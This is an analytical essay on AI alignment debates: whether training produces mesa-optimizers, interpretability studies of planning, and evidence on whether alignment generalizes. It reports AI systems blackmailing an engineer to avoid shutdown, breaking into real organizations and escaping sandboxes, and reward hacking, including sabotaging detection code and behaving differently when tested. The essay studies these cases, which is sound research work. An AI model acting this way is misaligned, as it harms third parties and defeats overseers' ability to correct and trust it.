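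He hopes that instruction-following will continue to carry over to new situations about as well as it has so far, at least until AIs can do a great deal of alignment research. He considers it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange motives to restrain AIs smarter than people, and he wants to stop doing so quickly. He and the authors therefore disagree mainly about a limited period and about AIs of intermediate ability. His reply is strong against the claim that motives must be exactly right, but it doesn't give developers a way to confirm that a refusal will hold.

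### Is training chaotic or learnable?

Yudkowsky and Soares write in chapter 4 that a powerful AI's preferences might be chaotic enough that a second attempt at building it would give a different result. They argue similarly in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that rerunning evolution from about the level of jellyfish would almost certainly not produce human values again.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to be even less likely to produce such values. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, so natural selection had to find compact solutions. Making people really care about their friends was a compact way to make them look like good friends. Gradient descent adjusts billions of parameters directly and can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it has less need for that solution, though they grant that it is still somewhat biased towards simple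 solutions.

The critic who objected to counting possible goals also thinks superintelligence is terrifying, but argued that this bias is much more important than MIRI's public writing suggests. The critic was responding to an essay by a MIRI staff member that compared training to a drawing test that a great many shapes could pass. To show that training is more regular than that, the critic cited 2018 work by Draxler and colleagues, who found continuous paths of low loss between the results of separate training runs. Such paths would be surprising if the runs had ended in unrelated places. Moschella and colleagues found in 2022 that models trained on different data had learned internal representations so similar that one model could use another's without further training.

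The critic's other example was a training method in which a language model, instead of people, rates the answers of the model being trained. If the outcome of training were close to unpredictable, this method should fail badly, but it works, in some cases better than human ratings.

Another member of MIRI's staff replied that the simplest pattern in the data may not be the one developers intended. The critic largely accepted this and wanted MIRI to make that argument instead. If training is regular, the danger is that developers choose the wrong data or reward the wrong things, especially once AIs train other AIs on more material than people can inspect.

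Yudkowsky and Soares's best example supports the critic's case. They write that AIs have learned to seek approval over what is good for people, as theory had predicted for decades. A failure that theory predicts is not chaotic in outline, though its details might be. The argument from ambiguous data works just as well if training is perfectly regular, because training could then produce the wrong goal every time. However, regular training would improve the outlook for item 17. Developers may be unable to choose an AI's goals today, but if training follows learnable rules, they could discover many of those rules on weaker systems before the first critical try.

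### Breeding instead of natural selection

Paul Christiano objected to the evolutionary analogy in 2022, arguing that developers can shape training deliberately, as animal breeders do. He thought that if people were bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, they would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people carefully ran the breeding programme, he thought it might fail only far beyond current human abilities. *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes a similar revision to chapter 4. None of the four articles on the book's website answers it.

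A MIRI staff member gave an answer in an online discussion, describing it as personal but probably close to MIRI's position. The staff member's example was that tigers are bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green. Selection acted on how visible tigers were to prey, and the result was bizarre in a respect that selection did not act on. Similarly, developers can put pressure only on the traits they know to test. Dog breeders start from an animal whose basic nature is familiar, yet they still produced pugs that struggle to breathe.

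Someone pointed out that the tiger is well hidden from its prey, so selection fully succeeded in producing the trait it favored. By that analogy, developers would get the traits they care about, along with some oddities. The critic of the chaos argument added that some oddities are harmless, such as chatbots leading people to use the word "delve" more often. The tiger example therefore shows that selection has side effects, but MIRI needs a further argument that an AI's side effects would be lethal.

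The comparison with pugs supports MIRI's argument better, because breeders wanted healthy dogs and could see that pugs were unhealthy. But breeders have far cruder tools than developers, who can specify billions of examples of the behaviour they want. In Christiano's version, the breeders also improve along with the people they breed, so they never have to judge anyone much more capable than themselves. Developers would similarly need each trusted AI to help supervise the next, and this would fail if one generation only appeared friendly.

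## Do trained networks contain optimizers with goals of their own?

Developers who suspect that an AI only appears friendly could look inside it for its real goal, but this works only if the goal exists there in a form they can recognize. A mesa-optimizer would contain its goal in such a form, because it searches over its options and scores them by an objective represented inside it. The 2022 arguments don't depend on training producing mesa-optimizers, but whether it does affects what developers could do about a wrong goal.

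Hubinger and colleagues defined mesa-optimizers by their internal algorithm, so a full demonstration that a network is one would show that it searches over several courses of action and chooses between them. It would also show which part of the network represents the objective, and that the search uses this part. Finally, researchers should be able to change the objective without changing the search, and the network should then pursue the new objective just as skilfully. If they can't, the "objective" may only describe what the search tends to produce.

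Researchers mainly use probes and interventions for this. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict information, such as a future move, from a network's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). In an intervention, researchers change the activations to see whether the network's behaviour changes too. Probes alone are weak evidence. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future outputs, even though the task requires no planning.

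### A network that plans in Sokoban

The best evidence of a learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Several groups have studied a recurrent network called DRC, which runs its computation several times before each move. Its designers gave it no explicit model of the game and no planning procedure, and it learned to play from reward.

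In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to decode, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the probes' outputs formed routes between boxes and targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the decoded plans became more accurate.

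They then tested whether the agent used these plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the agent's activations to mark the short route as unused and point the first step down the long one. Making this change at the network's last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size had these effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts.

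In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues had already found a plan inside such a network, and the plan predicted the network's actions about 50 steps ahead. The network also learned to pace in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of the algorithm. The network's memory contains 96 grids, each laid out like the board, and 59 of them hold routes. High activity on a square in one of these grids means that a box there will move in a particular direction, such as right. Activity starts next to the boxes and targets, and the network's weights spread it one square at a time along possible routes. Walls add negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked route and erases it, so another route can grow.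 When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Interventions supported this account. Erasing what the 59 route grids had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 grids lowered it by 10.5%. In one level, the researchers made the activity at a wall positive, and the network planned a route through it.

A process that extends alternatives, backtracks and chooses between them is a search in any reasonable sense. It is less clear whether the network has an explicit objective. Targets produce positive activity, obstacles produce negative activity, and the network chooses between routes by the strength of their activity, so the activity works somewhat like a score. But the training reward also subtracted 0.1 for every step, and the activity in the route grids doesn't measure route length. The network usually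 takes short routes, but only because they tend to connect first.

To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route was three squares short of the target and the shorter one was two, it chose the shorter route.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist, and that the values this one learned differ from its training reward in a harmless way. They make a strong case that the network searches, but its objective only partly fits the 2019 definition. Its preference for short routes comes from the way the search spreads, so nobody could make it favour long routes by finding a stored preference and reversing it.

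It is also a small network whose memory has a cell for each square of the board, which suits this kind of search. The same structures appeared in four more networks trained from different random starting points, but all had the same design. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a different design and in a small version of Pac-Man. They left open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

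### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine in which a neural network guides a search program written by people. The search program doesn't count as a mesa-optimizer, because training didn't produce it. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies the network alone, which can choose a move in a single pass. The paper uses about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network didn't.

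In each chess puzzle, researchers replaced the network's activations for one square with those from a slightly altered position. The square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, mattered unusually often. Replacing its activations in a middle layer could lower the probability the network gave the right move from 50% to 13%. A probe could also identify that square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

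This shows that the network represents future moves and uses them. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it compares different lines of play, which they would have called search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line. That is closer to search, but neither experiment identified an objective for scoring those lines.

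Later work found that the look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move Leela would have chosen at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle or late layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, and almost half of them ended in checkmate. In 97% of them, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the right move than after the one it chose.

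The last layers tended to replace sacrifices and attacks with safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The training objective would have put about 93% of its weight on the right move in these positions, so it wasn't at fault. The network had apparently learned to favor safe moves, which suits ordinary positions, and this overrode the result of its look-ahead. Someone who had found only the look-ahead would have mispredicted the network's move.

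### Plans and goals in language models

Von Oswald and colleagues proposed in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learn to optimize as they process their input. They hypothesized that a transformer trained to predict the next item in a sequence fits a small internal model to the items so far and improves it by gradient descent. They showed that simplified transformers can do this in theory.

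If the hypothesis is right, such a network searches over the parameters of the small model, with the objective of reducing that model's prediction error. But this objective closely resembles the one its developers trained it on, and the search doesn't choose actions in the world. A network could therefore fit the 2019 definition without being an agent, and finding one would be little evidence about whether training produces agents with the wrong goals.

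Rhyming gives better evidence about planning. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes couplets. Given a first line about grabbing a carrot, the model ended the second with "rabbit". A representation of that word influenced the words leading up to it, and altering such representations changed both the final word and the words before it.

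Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same two effects in the open Qwen-3 models. The model's representation of a planned word has to cause the model to produce that word later, and it has to shape the words before it. In a simple case, the 14-billion-parameter model completed "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" because it already represented "accountant". Suppressing that representation made the correct article less likely. In couplets, changing the rhyme features often changed the rhyme in the larger models, but the words leading up to it didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach. Even the largest model they analysed this way seldom planned far ahead.

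*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared how three families of open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, write rhyming couplets. In the largest models of all three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the model's internal state at the line break. Only Gemma-3-27B used the information stored there. Replacing it with information from a different couplet switched the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. The same replacement had almost no effect in the other models, because they continued to rely on the last word of the first line.

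*What's the plan?* (2026) reported evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, so the answer to whether smaller models plan seems to depend partly on the test. These experiments found a chosen word that guides a line or a phrase, which is part of a plan but a very modest goal. None of them identified a standard that a model uses to compare possible rhymes.

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) found a more flexible kind of goal in a coding model with 32 billion parameters. They had it write programs with several steps, such as checking a list for palindromes and then counting something. The outputs of 122 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, represented the next step. From these outputs they could describe the step in English more than 90% of the time, three tokens (short pieces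 of text) before the model began to write it. When they recorded these outputs while the model wrote a Python program and inserted them while it wrote a C++ program, the model usually wrote the same step in C++, using different code.

This goal is explicit, and researchers can move it without moving the code that carries it out. But the experiment found no search over alternative plans, and the goal came from the user. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly rereads the instructions, compares them with the code so far, and works on what is missing, rather than storing the goal as it writes. The researchers could switch the model to a different step halfway through by changing what the attention heads read from the instructions.

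The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than these, so the results are a poor guide to what such models contain. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size. They also suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage planning more than ordinary text prediction does, because a model trained this way must continue from its own badly planned beginnings. Today's agents also often compare options in written reasoning, but Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether such agents internally optimize a goal.

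### Wrong goals without a demonstrated search

Experiments had produced agents with wrong goals well before researchers found a learned search like the one in Sokoban. In the best-known case, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs past obstacles to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles. They still played skillfully, but without the goal of getting the coin. Putting the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer, as adding a blue door does in the maze example.

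An agent could behave this way by moving right and jumping when something is in the way, without comparing any plans. The experiment is clear evidence of inner misalignment in the wide sense, but it doesn't bear on whether training produces mesa-optimizers.

Shah and colleagues added cases with quite different learners. One agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it, although it received negative reward each time. A large language model had learned from examples to ask for the values of unknown variables before working out a sum. Given a sum with no unknowns, it still asked a question first. Imitation or a simple habit could explain both behaviours, and neither experiment tested whether the network was running a search.

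In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues asked a language model with 20 billion parameters to find its way across a grid. When a locked door blocked the path, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. This resembles the key-chasing network that Barnett imagined in 2019, although the tendency was weak and the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of attempts.

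Probes recovered a rough map of the grid and several planned moves from the model's activations, and the model's actual moves were broadly consistent with them. These results show more than behaviour alone could, but they don't show that the model compared routes or that anything inside it represented the key as worth having.

None of these experiments found a network that competently searches for ways to satisfy a separate, harmful objective. Researchers have demonstrated search in the Sokoban network, whose values are nearly right, but not in the agents with plainly wrong goals. This doesn't show that the combination is unlikely in more capable systems, because researchers have reverse-engineered learned searches in only a few small domains.

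### Retargeting the search

If a network did contain a search with a separate objective, developers might be able to aim it directly. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget The Search*. Developers would use interpretability tools to find the search and where it stores its target. They would also find the network's concept of what they wanted it to pursue, then make that concept the target. Training would have to produce a capable search and the right concept, but not the right goal.

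This would answer item 17 of Yudkowsky's list, since developers could both check the goal and choose it. A clean mesa-optimizer, the kind of system the 2019 paper warned about, might therefore be easier to aim than a system whose goals are spread through its behaviour.

Developers would still have to pick out the right concept, which is the problem Yudkowsky called ontology identification. The concept would also have to still match what they intended under a powerful search, unlike the concept of happiness that led Soares's imagined AI to the opiate cells.

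Critics mainly doubt that capable systems will contain a search that anyone can retarget. One critic argued that a system that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't examine 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It may examine ten, or a million, and choose the best, but most of its skill then lies in coming up with those plans, and changing the target of the final choice wouldn't change which plans it comes up with.

Another critic used the example of Stockfish, a conventional chess program. Someone could change the goal of its search from winning to keeping as many pawns as possible. The program would still search, but much less effectively, because its shortcuts for judging whether a move helps to win and its tables of solved endgames would be useless for the new goal.

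The experiments partly support these critics. The Sokoban network's bias toward quickly completed routes comes from how its search runs, so changing the targets would not remove it. In Leela, changing what the look-ahead searches for might have little effect wherever the last layers override its result.

The coding model suggests that developers may be able to redirect a system even if it has no search, as long as it represents its current goal explicitly. But Sen Sharma and colleagues redirected a step that the user had asked for. To aim such a model in the sense of the 2022 essays, developers would have to control whatever makes it follow instructions at all, including when disobeying would serve some other goal better. They could use the 122 heads to identify which instruction the model is following without learning why it follows instructions.

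If an AI's goals are instead spread through many habits, developers have no single goal to replace. They would have to change the habits through training, as Turner recommends, and could test only the situations they thought of. Such an AI might also be less dangerous in situations far from its training, since habits that suit familiar levels don't provide a plan for unfamiliar ones.

Partial interpretability tools would be more useful for monitoring than for retargeting. A monitor that detected a model reasoning about how to make a pathogen could raise an alarm without identifying the model's ultimate goal. Retargeting can't work from such partial information, because developers have to find both the model's search process and its target before they can change the target.

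## Has alignment training kept up as AI systems became more capable?

Nobody can yet find a large model's ultimate goals by looking inside it, so most evidence about those goals comes from how the model behaves in new situations. If the capabilities-generalization argument is right, an AI should lose its alignment before its competence as its situation becomes less like those in its training. By late 2026, developers had trained several generations of models far more capable than any available when Soares wrote his essay, and had tested how far the models' alignment carried over to new situations.

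### The opposite thesis

Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, predicts the reverse. He started from a guess, made in passing in a paper about training language models on human feedback, that reward models usually generalize better than policies. In this method, the policy produces answers and the reward model scores them. Millidge thinks that values in general likewise generalize better than abilities, because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about.

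A reward model is often a small component on top of a large language model, and it works well although developers put little effort into training it. Checking a mathematical proof usually takes far less work than finding one. Young children know what they want, even in unfamiliar situations, long before they can get it. An AI that is unsure whether an outcome is good can be cautious and treat it as bad, but no such rule would help it carry out a difficult plan. Millidge argues that language models learn human values with almost no extra effort, because people discuss them constantly in the models' training text.

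People already have preferences about things that nobody can do yet. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes gives the example that he opposes making a super-plague even though he has no idea how to make one. An AI that had adopted people's preferences could therefore apply them to its own new abilities.

Most of Millidge's reasons are about judgment, though, and Soares also expected AIs to judge well. Millidge concludes that AIs become less likely to misunderstand our values as they become more capable. Soares can accept this because he doubts that an AI will act on what it understands. Millidge's thesis is strongest for an AI that plans by consulting a separate model of what is valuable, because better judgment would lead directly to better choices. Most of today's chatbots and agents don't work this way. Their developers use reward models during training, but the finished network chooses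 its outputs without one. Millidge admits that he doesn't fully understand how training instils values in this kind of agent, and he grants that a policy might exploit a reward model's errors if it optimized hard enough against that model.

An AI's judgment could therefore generalize further than its abilities, and its motives less far. To decide between Millidge and Soares, researchers need evidence about what AIs do when they stand to gain from behaving badly.

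### What would count as evidence

The threshold Soares had in mind is an AI able to threaten the whole world more or less by itself. He expected AIs below this threshold to improve on various measures of alignment and this improvement to give people a false sense of security, so good answers to moral questions did not reassure him. A full superintelligence without a sharp left turn would change his mind, but too late to affect what he worked on.

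Nobody can test Soares's main prediction until an AI passes the threshold, because good behaviour before then fits both his account and Millidge's. But people who cite the misbehaviour of current models as evidence for Soares can't also dismiss their good behaviour. Suppose someone thinks Soares and Millidge are equally likely to be right, and that a new model has a 60% chance of misbehaving seriously in some test if Soares is right and a 40% chance if Millidge is. Their confidence in Soares should then rise from 50% to 60% if the model misbehaves and fall to 40% if it behaves well.

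Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #178*, interpreted break-ins by OpenAI's models in July 2026 as exactly the type of misalignment that LessWrong had long worried about, and expected the problem to get worse by default. If the break-ins are evidence for that expectation, a lack of break-ins by later models is evidence against it. Soares is more consistent, since he said in advance that he would give little weight to one kind of success, but this means small failures also lend his prediction little support.

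Researchers can still test parts of the argument on existing models. They can measure whether alignment training carries over to situations unlike those it covered, and whether training that makes a model more capable also makes it less aligned.

### A little training with broad effects

Early in 2025, *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al.) showed that training a model on a narrow task could make its good behaviour break down well beyond that task. Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer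 security class.

The code was the same in both versions, so the model was apparently learning something about what kind of assistant would write it. Later research fits this explanation. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans, who worked on both projects, researchers can find something like a dial inside the model that turns a trait, such as maliciousness, up or down by comparing examples that show the trait with examples that don't. Evans also warns that removing visibly bad outputs may not be enough in the common practice of training cheaper models on the outputs of stronger ones, since unwanted traits could survive in subtler patterns.

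Emergent misalignment doesn't clearly favour either account. Models can evidently extend good or bad behaviour far beyond the examples they learned it from, which Millidge would expect if they already have a general concept of good conduct. But the researchers neither intended nor predicted the result, which supports Yudkowsky's claim in item 17 that developers have no general way to choose what training puts into a network.

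GPT-4o learned nothing useful from the insecure code, so the experiment couldn't show whether becoming more skilful damages alignment. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) comes closer to testing this. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that allowed such cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, tests showed that it had also begun to misbehave in other ways. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

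Ordinary safety training on conversations made this model behave well in conversations but not when it worked as an agent. This is what the capabilities-generalization argument predicts, since the model's skills worked in both settings but its good behaviour in only one.

But the cause was different from the one Soares described. He expects a more competent AI to notice that its trained limits get in the way of its goals. In Anthropic's experiment, the broader misbehaviour largely disappeared when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still learned to cheat, so its skill at cheating can't have caused the broader misbehaviour. That misbehaviour seems to have depended on what cheating implied about the assistant's character, as with the insecure code.

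*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 post written at the interpretability company Goodfire, points out an asymmetry between capability and alignment that remains despite this result. Developers always make mistakes when they set up training. A model that exploits a mistake may still become more capable, because nearly any difficult task teaches general skills, but it won't become better aligned, because only carefully designed rewards will teach it human values. The post adds that a truly aligned model might score lower than its rivals, for example because it doesn't flatter its graders. The reward-hacking study illustrates the first point and suggests that flawed tasks will do more damage as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

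Training can spread good behaviour too. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach a model beneficial traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model improved on those traits in scenarios absent from its training. It also improved on 44 other evaluations, covering topics including deception, honesty, sycophancy and reward hacking. These evaluations differed from the training in their subjects, tasks and grading methods. Soares could reply that he had predicted that alignment scores would improve before the sharp left turn. Still, the breadth of the improvement is evidence against the view that alignment training teaches only separate habits.

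### Teaching a model why

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of successful generalization. The research started from a failure in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios that gave an AI a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Other companies' models sometimes did similar things.

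Kutasov and colleagues traced the problem mainly to a gap in Claude's safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, which had been enough while people mostly used Claude to chat. When Claude began to use tools and work as an agent, it met situations that the training didn't cover. They think it then relied on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

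This is a small but real case of alignment failing to keep up with capabilities. Claude's new abilities put it in new situations, where it remained competent but only partly kept its good behaviour. Nothing catastrophic followed, so Anthropic could study the failure and try to fix it.

The obvious fix was to train the model on scenarios like those in the test. Kutasov and colleagues compared several versions of this training with training on very different examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after each kind of training, using three kinds of scenario in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

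| Training examples | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users about the users' own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

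Examples of good behaviour alone helped surprisingly little, even though they closely resembled the test. Giving reasons made a large difference. To produce the advice examples, Claude wrote a response and then revised it to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. Without that revision, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

The researchers also ran a separate automated audit of a wider range of bad behaviour. Training on scenarios like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, and the model that had learned from advice did best overall. Anthropic had used test-like scenarios in training Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than later models such as Claude Opus 4.5.

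Soares had warned about this kind of false reassurance, where a measure of alignment improves but the alignment itself changes little. But the audit exposed the problem, and the researchers found a better method. Training the model on a small amount of advice to other people changed how it acted when its own goals were at stake, which is hard to explain if training on moral questions improves only a model's understanding. This is the best evidence for Millidge's view in these experiments, because it suggests that a small amount of training can connect a model's knowledge of values to its behaviour.

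However, the model's abilities stayed roughly the same throughout this comparison, so it did not test whether alignment would keep up as they grew. Kutasov and colleagues partly tested this by training small Claude models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. With enough of this material, this kind of training cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate run, the benefit of the constitutional documents survived further reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, so it encouraged the same behavior as the documents. A harder test would use reinforcement learning that rewarded only results. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that encourage cheating.

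### Results that don't carry over

Other researchers have had less success training models on documents. Alignment midtraining means training a model on texts about AI behaviour after it has learned from ordinary text but before its final training as an assistant. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that it had a clear effect in tests that closely resembled the training documents, but that the effect faded as the tests became less similar. In realistic conversations and agent tasks, models trained on documents about aligned AIs scored about the same as models trained on documents about misaligned ones.

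OpenAI's findings conflict with Anthropic's, though OpenAI called them preliminary and the two companies used different models, documents and tests. The findings also don't fit the capabilities-generalization argument especially well, because the effects of documents about bad behaviour faded too. Later training seems to have overwritten whatever the models had learned, good or bad.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger effect with a related method. The researchers first trained models on documents about different specifications, which are statements of how a model should behave, and then gave them identical alignment training. The models could still end up with different values, depending on which specification they had read about. As with the invented maze agent and its 31 possible goals, the same examples were compatible with more than one set of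 values. This is what worries MIRI, but the researchers also found a way for developers to influence which values a model adopts.

Anthropic's interpretability team took a gloomier view at the end of the year. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This was a judgment about Anthropic's experience, with no experiment to support it, but it came from the same company as *Teaching Claude Why*, seven months later. Lindsey's team had shifted its work towards immediate safety problems, partly because Claude and other AIs had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

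Both assessments may be right. Only some training carries over widely, and developers find out which by trying it. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their best methods work. Trial and error can improve a model's alignment considerably, but developers need a trustworthy test to know when they have succeeded.

### Break-ins and repairs

The attacks that Lindsey mentioned were part of a series. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several from 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Mowshowitz, the AI was trying to get the answers to a benchmark. Later that month, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organizations. Meta and Google reported similar incidents during tests of their own models' hacking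 skills.

In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave seven models hacking exercises on imitation company networks. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that investigators found 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model running without its safety filters, tried to manipulate a real programmer.

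These incidents look more like what Soares and Yudkowsky described than any of the laboratory results do. The models were skilful enough to leave the setting their developers had prepared, and they did not stay restrained outside it. Mowshowitz argues that the models are so intent on completing tasks that they use methods they know the user would not want. On this view, a limit is another obstacle to finishing the task, as in Yudkowsky's item 23.

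A simpler explanation is that developers reward models for completing tasks, and the models have learned to complete them. Such a model is pursuing the training objective too literally, which is an outer alignment failure, rather than pursuing a goal that nobody chose. The incidents don't show which explanation is right, because under either one, a model in a hacking exercise would sometimes hack more than it should.

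Anthropic tested how often its models would use passwords or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and its successor, Mythos 5.2, in 3.1%, Help Net Security reported in November 2026 in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Mythos 5.2 was also better at finding bugs, which suggests that greater capability doesn't have to weaken a model's restraint.

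Two other comparisons point the same way. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives automated misalignment scores that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discussed in December. The scores fall as the models get larger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The security company Gray Swan measured how often models cheated to get a higher score. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, but 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test had only 25 scenarios, so these rates are imprecise, but differences this large suggest that a model's behaviour depends heavily on how its developer trained it, and that the strongest models aren't necessarily the worst behaved.

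So far, companies have been able to repair failures of restraint after discovering them, as Shah and other advocates of trial and error predicted. Soares could accept all of these figures. They are stronger evidence against Mowshowitz's expectation that misalignment would get worse by default, though he could point out that Anthropic intervened.

### Models that recognize a test

All these scores are useful only if a model behaves in a test roughly as it would in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes this doubtful. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on interpretability research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at first seemed to have solved alignment because its misalignment rate in Anthropic's evaluations was 0%, but the model had recognized that it was being tested.

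The problem has grown since then. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This was a different test from Anthropic's sandbox. But suppose the model had considered this equally often in the sandbox, and had broken the rules only in three quarters of the cases where it didn't. Its overall rate would still have been only 0.75 × 4% = 3%, so a low average can't rule out this pattern. Nothing suggests that Mythos 5.2 actually behaved this way, and considering the possibility of a test is not the same as being convinced of it.

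Models don't always behave better when they suspect they are being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes research in which models respected warnings more often in real use than in a comparable test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the numbers from this research, in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' test results with anonymized records of real programming work. Each model did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

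Models that correctly identified the test as one of respecting warnings succeeded in 61.3% of attempts, while those that mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions succeeded in only 22.8%, presumably because they treated the warnings as an attack. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and six models is a small sample. Even so, test scores evidently depend on how a model interprets the test as well as on its values, and they can make those values look better or worse than they are.

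Test scores are still of some use for comparing models, because OpenAI found that models with better scores in the test also tended to do better in real use. The fall from 39% to 3.1% therefore probably reflects some real improvement, though how much is uncertain. The Anthropic experiments are harder to judge. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training predated the publication of the blackmail scenario, so the models could not have read about it, though they could still have found it artificial.

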